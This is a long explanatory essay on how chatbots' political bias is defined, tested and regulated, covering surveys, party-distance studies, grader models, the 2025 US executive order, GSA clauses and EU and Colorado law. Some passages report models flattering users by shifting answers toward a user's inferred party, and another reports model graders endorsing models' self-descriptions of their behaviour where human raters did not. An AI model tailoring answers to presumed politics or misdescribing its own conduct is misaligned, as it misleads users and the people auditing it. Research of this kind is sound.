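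### Where settled fact ends

A rule that truth outranks balance can be abused, because people can present their values as settled fact. Boykoff and Boykoff did something like this when they treated mandatory climate action as a scientific finding. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a study of how models vote on policy proposals, lists five topics with a stable expert consensus: the need to reduce carbon emissions, the safety of genetically modified organisms, the benefits of free trade, the effectiveness of water fluoridation and the importance of vaccination.

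The study cautions that experts can be wrong. The five items also differ in kind. Whether fluoride reduces tooth decay is a factual question, but the "benefits of free trade" are partly a matter of values. Trade can make a country richer while some of its workers lose their jobs, and economists have no special authority on whether that outcome is fair. A developer who treated all five items as facts would be taking sides in some political disputes. Developers are more tempted to do this now that "truth-seeking" is a term in US government contracts.

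The best reply is to separate the factual questions in a dispute from the value questions. A $15 minimum wage raises factual questions about how many jobs it would eliminate and how much it would raise other workers' pay. A chatbot should answer these as accurately as the research allows, whichever party likes the result. How many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay is a value question, and a chatbot should present the main positions on it fairly. Abortion raises both kinds of question too. Researchers can count how many women travel elsewhere after a ban, but the moral status of a fetus is a value question that such data can't settle.

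Separating the factual parts of a question from the value judgements solves much of the problem, but someone still has to choose which facts to mention. An answer about the minimum wage that accurately described job losses but ignored pay would be slanted. How much evidence is enough to call something settled also depends partly on values, because a mistake in one direction may do more harm than a mistake in the other. People who fear unemployment may want to act on weaker evidence of job losses than people who fear poverty would accept. Still, these disagreements are narrower than a dispute about whether the whole minimum-wage question is a matter of fact or opinion.

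### Telling accuracy from slant

Accuracy can't explain a left-leaning answer to a value question, so whether a lean comes from following the evidence is mainly a question about factual answers. The most direct test uses two equally difficult sets of factual questions, one with answers that are awkward for the left and one with answers that are awkward for the right. A model that leans only because it follows the evidence should do about equally well on both.

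*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* comes close to this design. Its researchers took 10,490 causal findings from leading economics and finance journals and identified 1,056 on which pro-government and pro-market views predict different results. In 878 of these, the published result matched one of the two predictions. On average, 20 models were right 70% of the time when the result matched the pro-government prediction and 60% when it matched the pro-market one. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on the pro-government results, and matching the questions for difficulty reduced the average gap only from 10.5 to 9.5 percentage points.

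Accuracy alone doesn't predict such a gap, but base rates can explain some of it. About 58% of the 878 published results matched the pro-government view. A model that guessed at random in those proportions would be right on 58% of the pro-government results and 42% of the pro-market ones. Of the models' answers that matched either view, 59.5% were pro-government, less than two points above the published share. The models were therefore nearly unbiased on average in the statistical sense, even though their unequal error rates favoured one side.

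Not every model shows this gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better on the pro-market results, and the newest models in the study tended in that direction. Published research may itself favour some results over others, so even this test depends on the research it uses as a reference.

If a model leans left only because the evidence favours the left, the claims it makes up should not tend to lean left. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gave four small or old models questions to answer using only a supplied news article, and used 21,727 articles in all. A classifier labelled 67.5% of the sentences the articles did not support as left-leaning. When the article came from a right-leaning outlet, the share was still 63%.

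This suggests slant but doesn't prove it. A sentence can be unsupported by the article and still be true. The classifier was also only moderately accurate, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be more accurate for one side than the other. Running the classifier on the sentences the articles did support would show whether it labels most text left-leaning.

An easier test is to change who is asking, because the facts don't depend on the user's party. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models gave more right-leaning answers when told the user was a conservative Republican. The models that originally leaned furthest left shifted the most. Accuracy can't explain this shift, so at least part of the original lean must have had another cause, such as tailoring answers to the user's presumed preferences.

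A tester can also check what a model knows before asking it to judge a claim. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) found that ChatGPT rejected a disproportionate number of statements about the AfD, a right-wing German party, even when it lacked the knowledge to tell whether they were true. Rejecting a claim because of the party it concerns is not accuracy, even if the claim happens to be false.

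None of these tests would detect a chatbot that makes no errors but leaves out facts that one side would rather not hear. For the minimum wage, a tester could list equal numbers of findings that are awkward for supporters of a rise and for opponents, with the two lists about equally relevant and well established, then count how often each finding appears in answers to open questions. If the model stated all of them correctly when asked directly but regularly omitted the ones awkward for supporters, its lean would come from selection, even if every sentence it wrote was true.

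## Who decides where the middle is: readers, parties or developers

A tester who lists as many awkward findings for supporters of a higher minimum wage as for opponents has decided that the debate has two sides. It could have four, since some people would abolish the minimum wage and others would raise it far beyond $15. Anyone who chooses which two requests form a pair, or which groups deserve room in an answer, makes the same decision.

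Judging equal treatment or slant therefore requires someone to name the sides and decide when a chatbot has treated them equally. Readers, political parties and developers could all do this, but they don't put the middle in the same place.

### Asking readers

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. The participants made 180,126 assessments, or 18 each. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, participants compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. Otherwise, someone who dislikes Elon Musk might have marked Grok down because of its owner. The *Washington Post* later reused the survey's questions for its own test.

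Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. In one answer that participants placed on the left, an Alibaba model wrote that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence.

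The researchers also tried instructing the models to be neutral. The new answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance", and participants saw less slant in them and rated their quality higher. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. Developers can reduce perceived slant this way with little effort, but the instruction may work partly by changing the tone. A model could call an issue complex and still give one side the better arguments.

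Hall describes a later round of the survey, covering models released by late summer 2025, in *AI's Political Architecture*. This time participants placed Grok furthest to the left, and even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that scored as unslanted. That is encouraging for developers who want to be neutral, but people may also be more willing to call an answer unslanted if they like it.

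### Why agreement between the parties matters

Readers are poor judges of bias against their own side. In a study published in 1985, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian students at Stanford the same television news coverage of the 1982 massacre in Sabra and Shatila, two districts of Beirut where many Palestinian refugees lived. Each group noticed more negative than positive references to its own side and expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against that side. Students who knew more about the conflict saw more bias, so choosing better-informed readers would not have helped.

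Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, and later studies have found it in coverage of subjects from immigration to sport. The effect may depend on who seems to be speaking. In one experiment, people with strong views on genetically modified food thought an article was hostile when it looked like a newspaper story, but not when it looked like a student's essay. Readers probably see a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users as more like a newspaper than a student.

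A complaint from one party is therefore weak evidence of bias, because partisans would complain about a fair answer too. Suppose people rate answers from −3 (favours the left) to +3 (favours the right), and everyone sees an answer as one point more hostile to their own side than it is. Republicans will give a fair answer −1 and Democrats will give it +1. If the answer really leans left by two points, Republicans will give it −3 and Democrats −1. Both parties place the answer on the left only in the second case.

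That is roughly what Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found. Democrats had no obvious motive to say that chatbots favoured them, and the hostile media effect should have pushed their ratings the other way. In experiments with deliberately slanted news, both sides also recognise the slant, and the side it hurts sees more of it. However, the survey's result is more trustworthy in direction than in size. Averaging the two parties' ratings cancels their errors only if the errors are equally large, and several studies have found a stronger hostile media effect among conservatives.

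The agreement also can't show that the models' answers were unfair. A Democrat can recognise an argument for abolishing the death penalty as left-wing and still think it is a good answer. The researchers chose questions that depend on values, so they doubt that participants mistook facts for slant, but they caution that perceived slant is only one criterion a company or policymaker might use. Hall told Harrison that readers may not see a correct answer as neutral, and that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh their perceptions. In 2024, for example, when a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's memes had harmed society more, it left the judgment to each person.

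Readers of either party also can't object to an omission they don't know about, such as the fall in permits in the cities near the one with the rent cap.

### An answer that both sides accept

Stray's rule of maximum equal approval also relies on readers, but it asks each side whether it approves of an answer and not which way the answer leans. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn the rule into a formula and test it. Suppose three answers about the rent cap get these results:

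| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 30% |

The rule first removes any answer that can be improved on for one side at no cost to the other. Answer C goes, because both sides prefer B. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier, P. From these, the rule picks the one with the smallest gap in approval:

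y* = the answer y in P with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval. The gap is 40 points for A and zero for B, so B wins.

Stray's original wording could favour an answer that both sides liked less than another, as long as they approved of it equally. Removing the inferior answers first corrects this.

To test the rule, Stray and colleagues took 200 prompts on 20 issues from Reddit posts, some calm and some heated. They collected eight answers to each prompt. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote the other three, of which two argued for opposite sides and the third gave each side a short paragraph. The 7,434 American participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 0 means strong disagreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" and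 1 means strong agreement.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

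The two-paragraph answer won on 60% of the issues, and each side liked it almost as much as an answer that argued that side's case. Grok's default answers show why the rule needs both steps. They reached the frontier on only one issue in 20, because other answers usually pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. A tester who looked only at balance would have ranked them with the best, since the two sides approved of them almost equally.

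These scores show only mild approval. On this scale, 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing, so 0.68 falls short of agreeing. On abortion, the conservative side's approval was 26% lower for the two-paragraph answer than for a one-sided answer. Stray and colleagues attribute drops of this size to people who object to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote that the question of school vouchers did not have two sides, because supporters of vouchers were simply wrong.

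The study sorted people by their position on each issue rather than by party. This was sensible because views on the death penalty and labour unions hardly followed the liberal-conservative divide. Grouping people as Democrats and Republicans would have put many of them on the wrong side of the death-penalty question.

### When approval rewards an omission

Approval is a poor guide to truth. Suppose one answer about the rent cap includes the fact that permits fell just as much in neighbouring cities, and 75% of supporters but only 45% of opponents approve of it. A second answer leaves this fact out, and 60% of each side approve. The rule selects the second answer because both sides approve of it equally.

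Stray and colleagues expect that readers will often prevent this by marking down answers that leave out good arguments for their own side. In the example, supporters who know about the neighbouring cities would notice the omission and withhold approval. But this works only if one side knows the missing fact and wants it included.

The rule fails if the omissions suit both sides. Suppose rent growth had also begun to slow before the cap took effect, which supporters would rather not hear. An answer that reports both awkward facts might win approval from 50% of each side, and one that reports neither might win 70%. The rule would then eliminate the more informative answer in its first step, because both sides prefer the evasive one.

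Stray and colleagues avoid much of the problem by testing only questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and leave their method's effect on factual accuracy to future research. *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), an earlier proposal by Stray, lists telling the truth as a separate goal. The natural fix is to check answers for accuracy and important omissions first, and use the two sides' approval only to choose among those that pass, but then someone other than the two sides has to decide which omissions are important.

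Someone also has to decide which positions count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position if enough people hold it. If a population of n people is to have k sides, every like-minded group of at least n/k people would be sure of a place. A view held by 30% of the public would therefore be sure of a place with four sides, where the threshold is 25%, but not with two, where it is 50%. Wikipedia's rule of due weight could lead to the opposite decision, because it is based on reliable sources instead of the number of people who hold a view.

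### The middle of a party system

Parties publish their positions, so a tester can compare a chatbot's output with those positions without relying on readers' impressions. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from popular voting-advice websites, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, policy briefs and Instagram captions. Each request had a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version. Six models produced a total of 148,302 texts.

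Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text on a scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it. The researchers converted the labels into scores from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each issue, using only the neutral requests. They then measured the distance between each model and Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 issues.

All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party and the main centre-left one, but the differences were small. Claude was 1.48 points from the Social Democrats and 1.60 from the Moderates, the main centre-right party, while Grok was 1.49 points from both. No difference between parties remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the October press release announcing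 the study, treats Grok as the exception because of its texts on migration, crime and gender.

The distances are weak evidence that the other models are in the middle. Parties could score only −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each issue. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, so it would be between one and two points from every party. It would be nearest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics. This matters most for GPT, whose texts were mostly balanced on 77 of the 107 issues.

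A model can also have an average score near zero even if many of its texts are one-sided. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 37 against and 25 that were neutral or ambivalent. Its score of −0.46 suggests only mild opposition.

The wording of the requests may also have encouraged models to agree with the proposals. In the paper's example, the "neutral" request is for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model argued mostly against any of the 107 proposals when the request was neutral. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although the Swedish parties that most want the repeal strongly oppose a third gender. These five models may have argued for whatever the request proposed. Grok opposed the third gender and strongly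 supported the repeal (+1.92), so a habit of agreeing can't explain its conservative direction on gender.

Bruinsma and colleagues have not yet finished checking Gemini's labels against human judgments. Their results for single issues, where the models differed by a point or more, are more informative than the overall distances.

### Near the centre but uneven between parties

A Danish study shows that a model can seem moderate and still favour particular parties. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes tests from February and March 2026 in which models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, answered questionnaires written for Danish election candidates. All the models came out at the centre or to its left, near the Social Democrats and a green party called The Alternative.

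Next, the researchers created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots to recommend parties to them. The chatbots recommended the Red-Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some chatbots never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. The favoured parties come from the far left, the centre and the economic right, so no one could have predicted the pattern from the models' own position near the Social Democrats. A shortage of suitable voters can't easily explain it either, if the fictional voters included some with the views of Venstre's own candidates.

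According to SCE's *Wie politisch neutral ist KI wirklich?*, researchers in Munich had ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek answer the 38 statements in the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2025 election, and the answers were mostly centre-left and particularly close to the Greens. Yet Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, found that Gemini 3 Flash recommended the right-wing AfD too often. They gave it the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 German survey respondents, and it suggested the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula for matching voters with parties did. It hardly ever suggested Die Linke or the BSW, two parties on the economic left. Following its advice would still have improved the match between most respondents' views and their party's.

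The two German studies show that a tester can't infer the lean of a model's voting advice from the lean of its own answers, or the reverse. Because they used different models, they don't show that any single model leans left in its answers and right in its advice. Voting advice should aim to match each voter with the party that fits, not to sit in the middle of the party system. An unbiased adviser might therefore recommend the largest party to 30% of voters and another to 3%.

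### Does "in the middle" mean unbiased?

The political middle differs between party systems. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar test in the United States, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the models look more central in Sweden partly because Swedish politics is further to the left. The same text in favour of tax-funded health care could be unremarkable in Stockholm and clearly left-wing in Texas.

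Parties' positions change, as public opinion does. Sweden's Social Democrats have shifted to the right on crime and defence, so a model whose positions hadn't changed would now be further to their left, even though it would treat users just as equally and select facts in the same way as before. A text that takes a central position can also be slanted, if it presents only the arguments for the central party's policy.

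The middle position among a country's parties is still a useful reference for detecting a model's political lean there. It is less arbitrary than the zero point of an online quiz because voters have had a chance to accept or reject the parties. But an answer that matches it may be unfair to people whose views no party represents, and the parties may have their facts wrong.

### Developers and their graders

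The developer chooses the middle if nobody else does. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* reports three companies' stated aims. Google says Gemini avoids favouring any ideology, Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, and OpenAI says ChatGPT is objective by default. These aims can conflict, because an objective answer may support one side's ideology when the evidence favours that side.

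To check whether they have met their aims, developers mostly use language models, because surveys are slow and expensive. Developers may instruct the grading model to penalise "one-sided" answers, but they can't specify how one-sided every possible sentence is. The model judges the rest using what it learned from its own training text, raters and rules. A company that grades its products with its own model therefore sets the middle twice, once in the written standard and again in the grader.

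In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects to companies grading their own models for political bias, comparing it to letting students mark their own exams. A model trained on slanted material may not detect the same slant in another text, just as partisans rarely think they are biased. Hall adds that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of the American public. Even an accurate grade would do little to persuade people who already distrust the company.

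Human graders are an imperfect standard too, because they disagree with one another. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, two experts independently applied the same rules to AI answers. Their agreement was 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.65 on which way it leaned, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The study's minimum acceptable level was 0.67. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three people and three models rate the political stance of 200 texts. The people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.77, and the models' ratings at 0.79.

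Models can rate answers about as consistently as people, but consistent graders may share a mistake. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, three models and three volunteers rated 100 answers on a left-right scale. The models' average ratings correlated with the volunteers' at 0.63, so the two shared only about 40% of their variation. That is enough to detect a broad trend but too little to settle a dispute about one answer. The volunteers also came from the researchers' laboratory, so they can't stand in for the public.

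There is some direct evidence of shared error. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how models described their own behaviour with how other models and people rated it. The model graders tended to agree with the self-descriptions, while the people did not. The study wasn't about politics, but a model might similarly describe itself as politically balanced, and another model might agree, even though readers on both sides saw a slant.

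Using several graders reduces the errors that differ between them, and choosing a grader from another company, as *Poli-Bias* did, guards against a model favouring its own family. Neither removes the errors that all the models share. Regularly comparing graders with panels of people from each side would be a better check. Hall has suggested training models on such panels' ratings, but thought in 2025 that models could not yet predict readers' perceptions accurately.

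### What a survey can settle

Two people who disagree about which way a chatbot leans could settle much of their dispute with a well-designed survey. They would first agree on the country, the questions and the sides. People from each side would then rate the chatbot's answers without knowing which model wrote them. They should also rate some deliberately one-sided texts, to show how they judge a slant of known direction. The survey would largely settle the dispute if most people on the supposedly favoured side agreed that the chatbot favours them.

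To catch omissions, the tester could again count how many facts from a list appear in each answer. This time, people from each side would write the list before reading any answers, and specialists would check it for accuracy. The tester would then find missing facts that most readers didn't know, as long as a panelist or specialist did.

Surveys can't show which country's middle a chatbot should use, how many people must hold a view before it counts as a side, or how much approval is worth giving up to include an unwelcome fact. Accurate surveys in Sweden and the United States might find different middles in the health-care debate. A developer that serves both countries could use a different middle in each, but it would then give people different answers to the same question. If it used one middle for both, many readers in at least one country would think its answers were slanted.

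## What governments have written into law and contracts

Governments that regulate or buy AI have to define bias in words that a court or a contracting officer can apply. Their definitions differ, and some documents use more than one. A dispute about pictures had a large influence on the US rules.

### The Gemini pictures

In February 2024, people who asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of popes, America's Founding Fathers or German soldiers in 1943 got images of people of several races. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It said it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

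The tuning was meant to counter unequal representation. Earlier image generators, which learned from pictures on the web, had tended to draw doctors and executives as white men. Showing a range of people makes sense when a user asks for "a doctor", since doctors vary. But when a user asks for the Founding Fathers, the pictures can be checked against the historical record, and the same tuning makes them systematically wrong, which is bias in the statistical sense. Many conservatives also accused Google of promoting a progressive view of race, which is closer to a complaint about slant.

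Google could have removed the historical errors by applying the tuning only to open requests, but people would still disagree about pictures of doctors. Some want the pictures to match the profession's actual makeup, and others want every group to appear equally often.

### The executive order of July 2025

President Trump signed an executive order about such cases, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. Without naming Gemini, the order describes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. It also describes one that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, and another that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order attributes all three to "ideological biases or social agendas", so it treats a factual error, unequal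 treatment and a judgment about values as one problem.

The order applies only to what federal agencies buy, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. Agencies may buy only language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. This is close to the statistical sense of bias, measured against the facts, but stricter in one way, because random mistakes also violate it. A chatbot that gave false balance on climate change would probably violate it too.

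The second principle, "ideological neutrality", is mostly about slant. It requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. An instruction to leave out one side's arguments could breach this rule even if every sentence in the answers was true.

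The word "intentionally" excludes any lean that comes from the training text or the raters without anyone planning it. Essayist, the invented model that gave only the left's case on 90 of 100 open questions, might comply with this part of the order if its lean arose by accident. A critic could argue that its answers still break the more general requirement to be neutral, but the sentence containing that requirement also mentions manipulation, which suggests intent.

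One reason to limit the rule to intentional bias is that a developer controls its own instructions far better than it controls the politics of a huge collection of text. The order also requires the budget office to allow for technical limitations. But users get the same one-sided answers whether or not anyone intended them. Intent is also hard for outsiders to prove, because testing a model's answers can show a political lean but not its cause.

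The order also allows judgments that users can readily see, and vendors can meet this condition by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A model with a deliberate political slant could therefore comply if its developer disclosed the slant. Such disclosure resembles the political label that Fisher and colleagues proposed and has the same weaknesses.

The order also doesn't clearly cover its most famous example, an image generator, because it defines a language model as one that gives natural-language responses. Agencies must consider separately whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI.

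### What the budget office asked vendors to show

On December 11, 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), keeps both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It doesn't bind national security systems, but it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where they can.

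For every language model it buys, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test results
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

None of these has to include a measure of political bias. An agency can ask for more if the planned use, such as a chatbot that answers the public, calls for it. The extra material can include system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. Vought's example of such a test is paired prompts on political topics. Agencies should avoid making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

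This approach lets an agency match the evidence to the tool's intended use. Vought notes that truthfulness will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The approach also leaves the choice of test largely to vendors. Anthropic could submit results from its paired prompts and OpenAI from its five-part test, but the two scores would reflect different definitions of bias. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

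Under the memo, an agency may also ask a vendor to list any changes it made to a model to comply with the rules of governments other than the US federal government. A developer that adjusted its model to comply with Colorado or European Union law might have to report the adjustment to a federal buyer, who could then ask whether it was ideological.

### Three versions of one contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. It published a draft in March 2026, a second in June and the final text in the autumn. The wording on bias changed considerably from each version to the next.

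| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows both principles | Ensure that it does | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty |
| Ban on ideological manipulation | Yes, naming DEI | Yes, without naming DEI | Removed |
| Government's right to run its own bias tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
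| Removal costs if the government ends the contract for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays up to a cap set in advance | Contractor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned intentional ideological judgments and left out the executive order's exception for those that users could readily see, so a contractor could not comply just by being open about them. It also allowed the government to keep its tests secret.

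The June draft eased most of the clause for contractors but made the section on bias stricter. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, point out that contractors could no longer defend themselves by showing that they had made commercial efforts. The draft also listed ways ideological content might get into a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. The government would have had to reveal its tests only if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a contractor.

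The final clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, dropped most of this. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause no longer bans partisan judgments and that its duty to make reasonable efforts now applies to factual answers. GSA kept most of the executive order's truth-seeking principle but removed the direct duty of neutrality.

The final clause still addresses neutrality in its inspection rules. The government may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it may suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. They must also notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases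 Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). If the government asks, they must provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles.

### Other agencies, other wording

The executive order and OMB's memo still apply, so agencies can write their own neutrality terms. The Department of Energy did this in May 2026 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which mixes different meanings of bias. It defines bias in the fairness sense, as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes", and links it to the government's obligation to serve all citizens equitably. A few lines later, it gives the executive order's definition of neutrality, which emphasizes what developers intend.

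The contract clause attached to the letter goes further, requiring that a model "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, whether or not anyone intended the result. Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and correct any material bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. Essayist might not have violated the order's rule about intent, but it would almost certainly violate this clause.

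The clause also requires truthful answers but doesn't state which duty prevails when the two conflict. For example, if a party denied that humans were warming the climate, an accurate answer would put that party's view at a disadvantage. A sensible official would not punish a vendor for this, and the executive order's wording gives no reason to, but a strict reading of the department's clause might give one.

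The Pentagon's approach is more flexible. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of October 20, 2026 that makes compliance with the White House's principles mandatory and supplies three templates. Officials use them to choose how much information to request, tell bidders what to submit, and write the requirements into contracts. They can adapt the templates' language to the risk of each purchase, so two vendors may have to prove neutrality in different ways.

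In a January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and made objectivity a main criterion for buying AI. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who considered the deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the strategy, objects that the Pentagon had not defined objectivity.

### Objections from contractors and civil-liberties groups

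Many contractors sell systems built on another company's model and say they cannot take responsibility for its politics. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, wrote in comments on the June draft that such firms can't generally "guarantee model neutrality". Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, also quotes Palantir, which called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of another company's model. Nvidia worried that the clause would exclude open models because their publishers may have no relationship with the government.

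The contractors have a financial interest in weaker rules, but their point about control is sound. A reseller can check a model's answers and change the system prompt, but it usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. A rule about results could still be fair if the reseller were free to choose another model, but not if every model on the market failed the test.

Civil-liberties groups are more concerned about who decides what counts as ideology. The Brennan Center (2025) argued that the executive order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. A company that wants federal contracts might avoid accurate statements about race or sex in case an official considers them DEI. This worry is reasonable because the order's definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, and does not distinguish explaining these ideas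 from endorsing them.

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but asks what "unsolicited ideological content" means (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks officials could still use the final clause to put political pressure on vendors, though less easily than under the drafts.

### Europe and Colorado: bias as discrimination

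Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.

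Article 10 therefore combines the fairness sense of bias with some statistical concerns about sampling. A provider has to deal with a skewed dataset even if nobody skewed it on purpose. The article doesn't require political neutrality. An ordinary chatbot with a left-wing lean is not a high-risk system just because people ask it about politics, though a system intended to influence how people vote can be. However, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds of political opinion, so a hiring program that marked down members of one party could raise a problem under Article 10 that a one-sided answer about taxes would not.

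Colorado passed a law in May 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined this as unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on traits such as race, sex, age and disability. Its list of traits did not include political views.

Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026. It argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts to fit the state's views (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). The US Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Three days later, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

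Colorado then replaced the law before it took effect. The new law, signed on May 14, 2026, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and mainly requires companies to tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its starting date as January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the new law voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's discriminatory use of these tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

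### Can a rule against discrimination force a model to lie?

A December 2025 executive order on state AI laws warned that Colorado's original law might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department similarly argued in court that the law distorted models' outputs.

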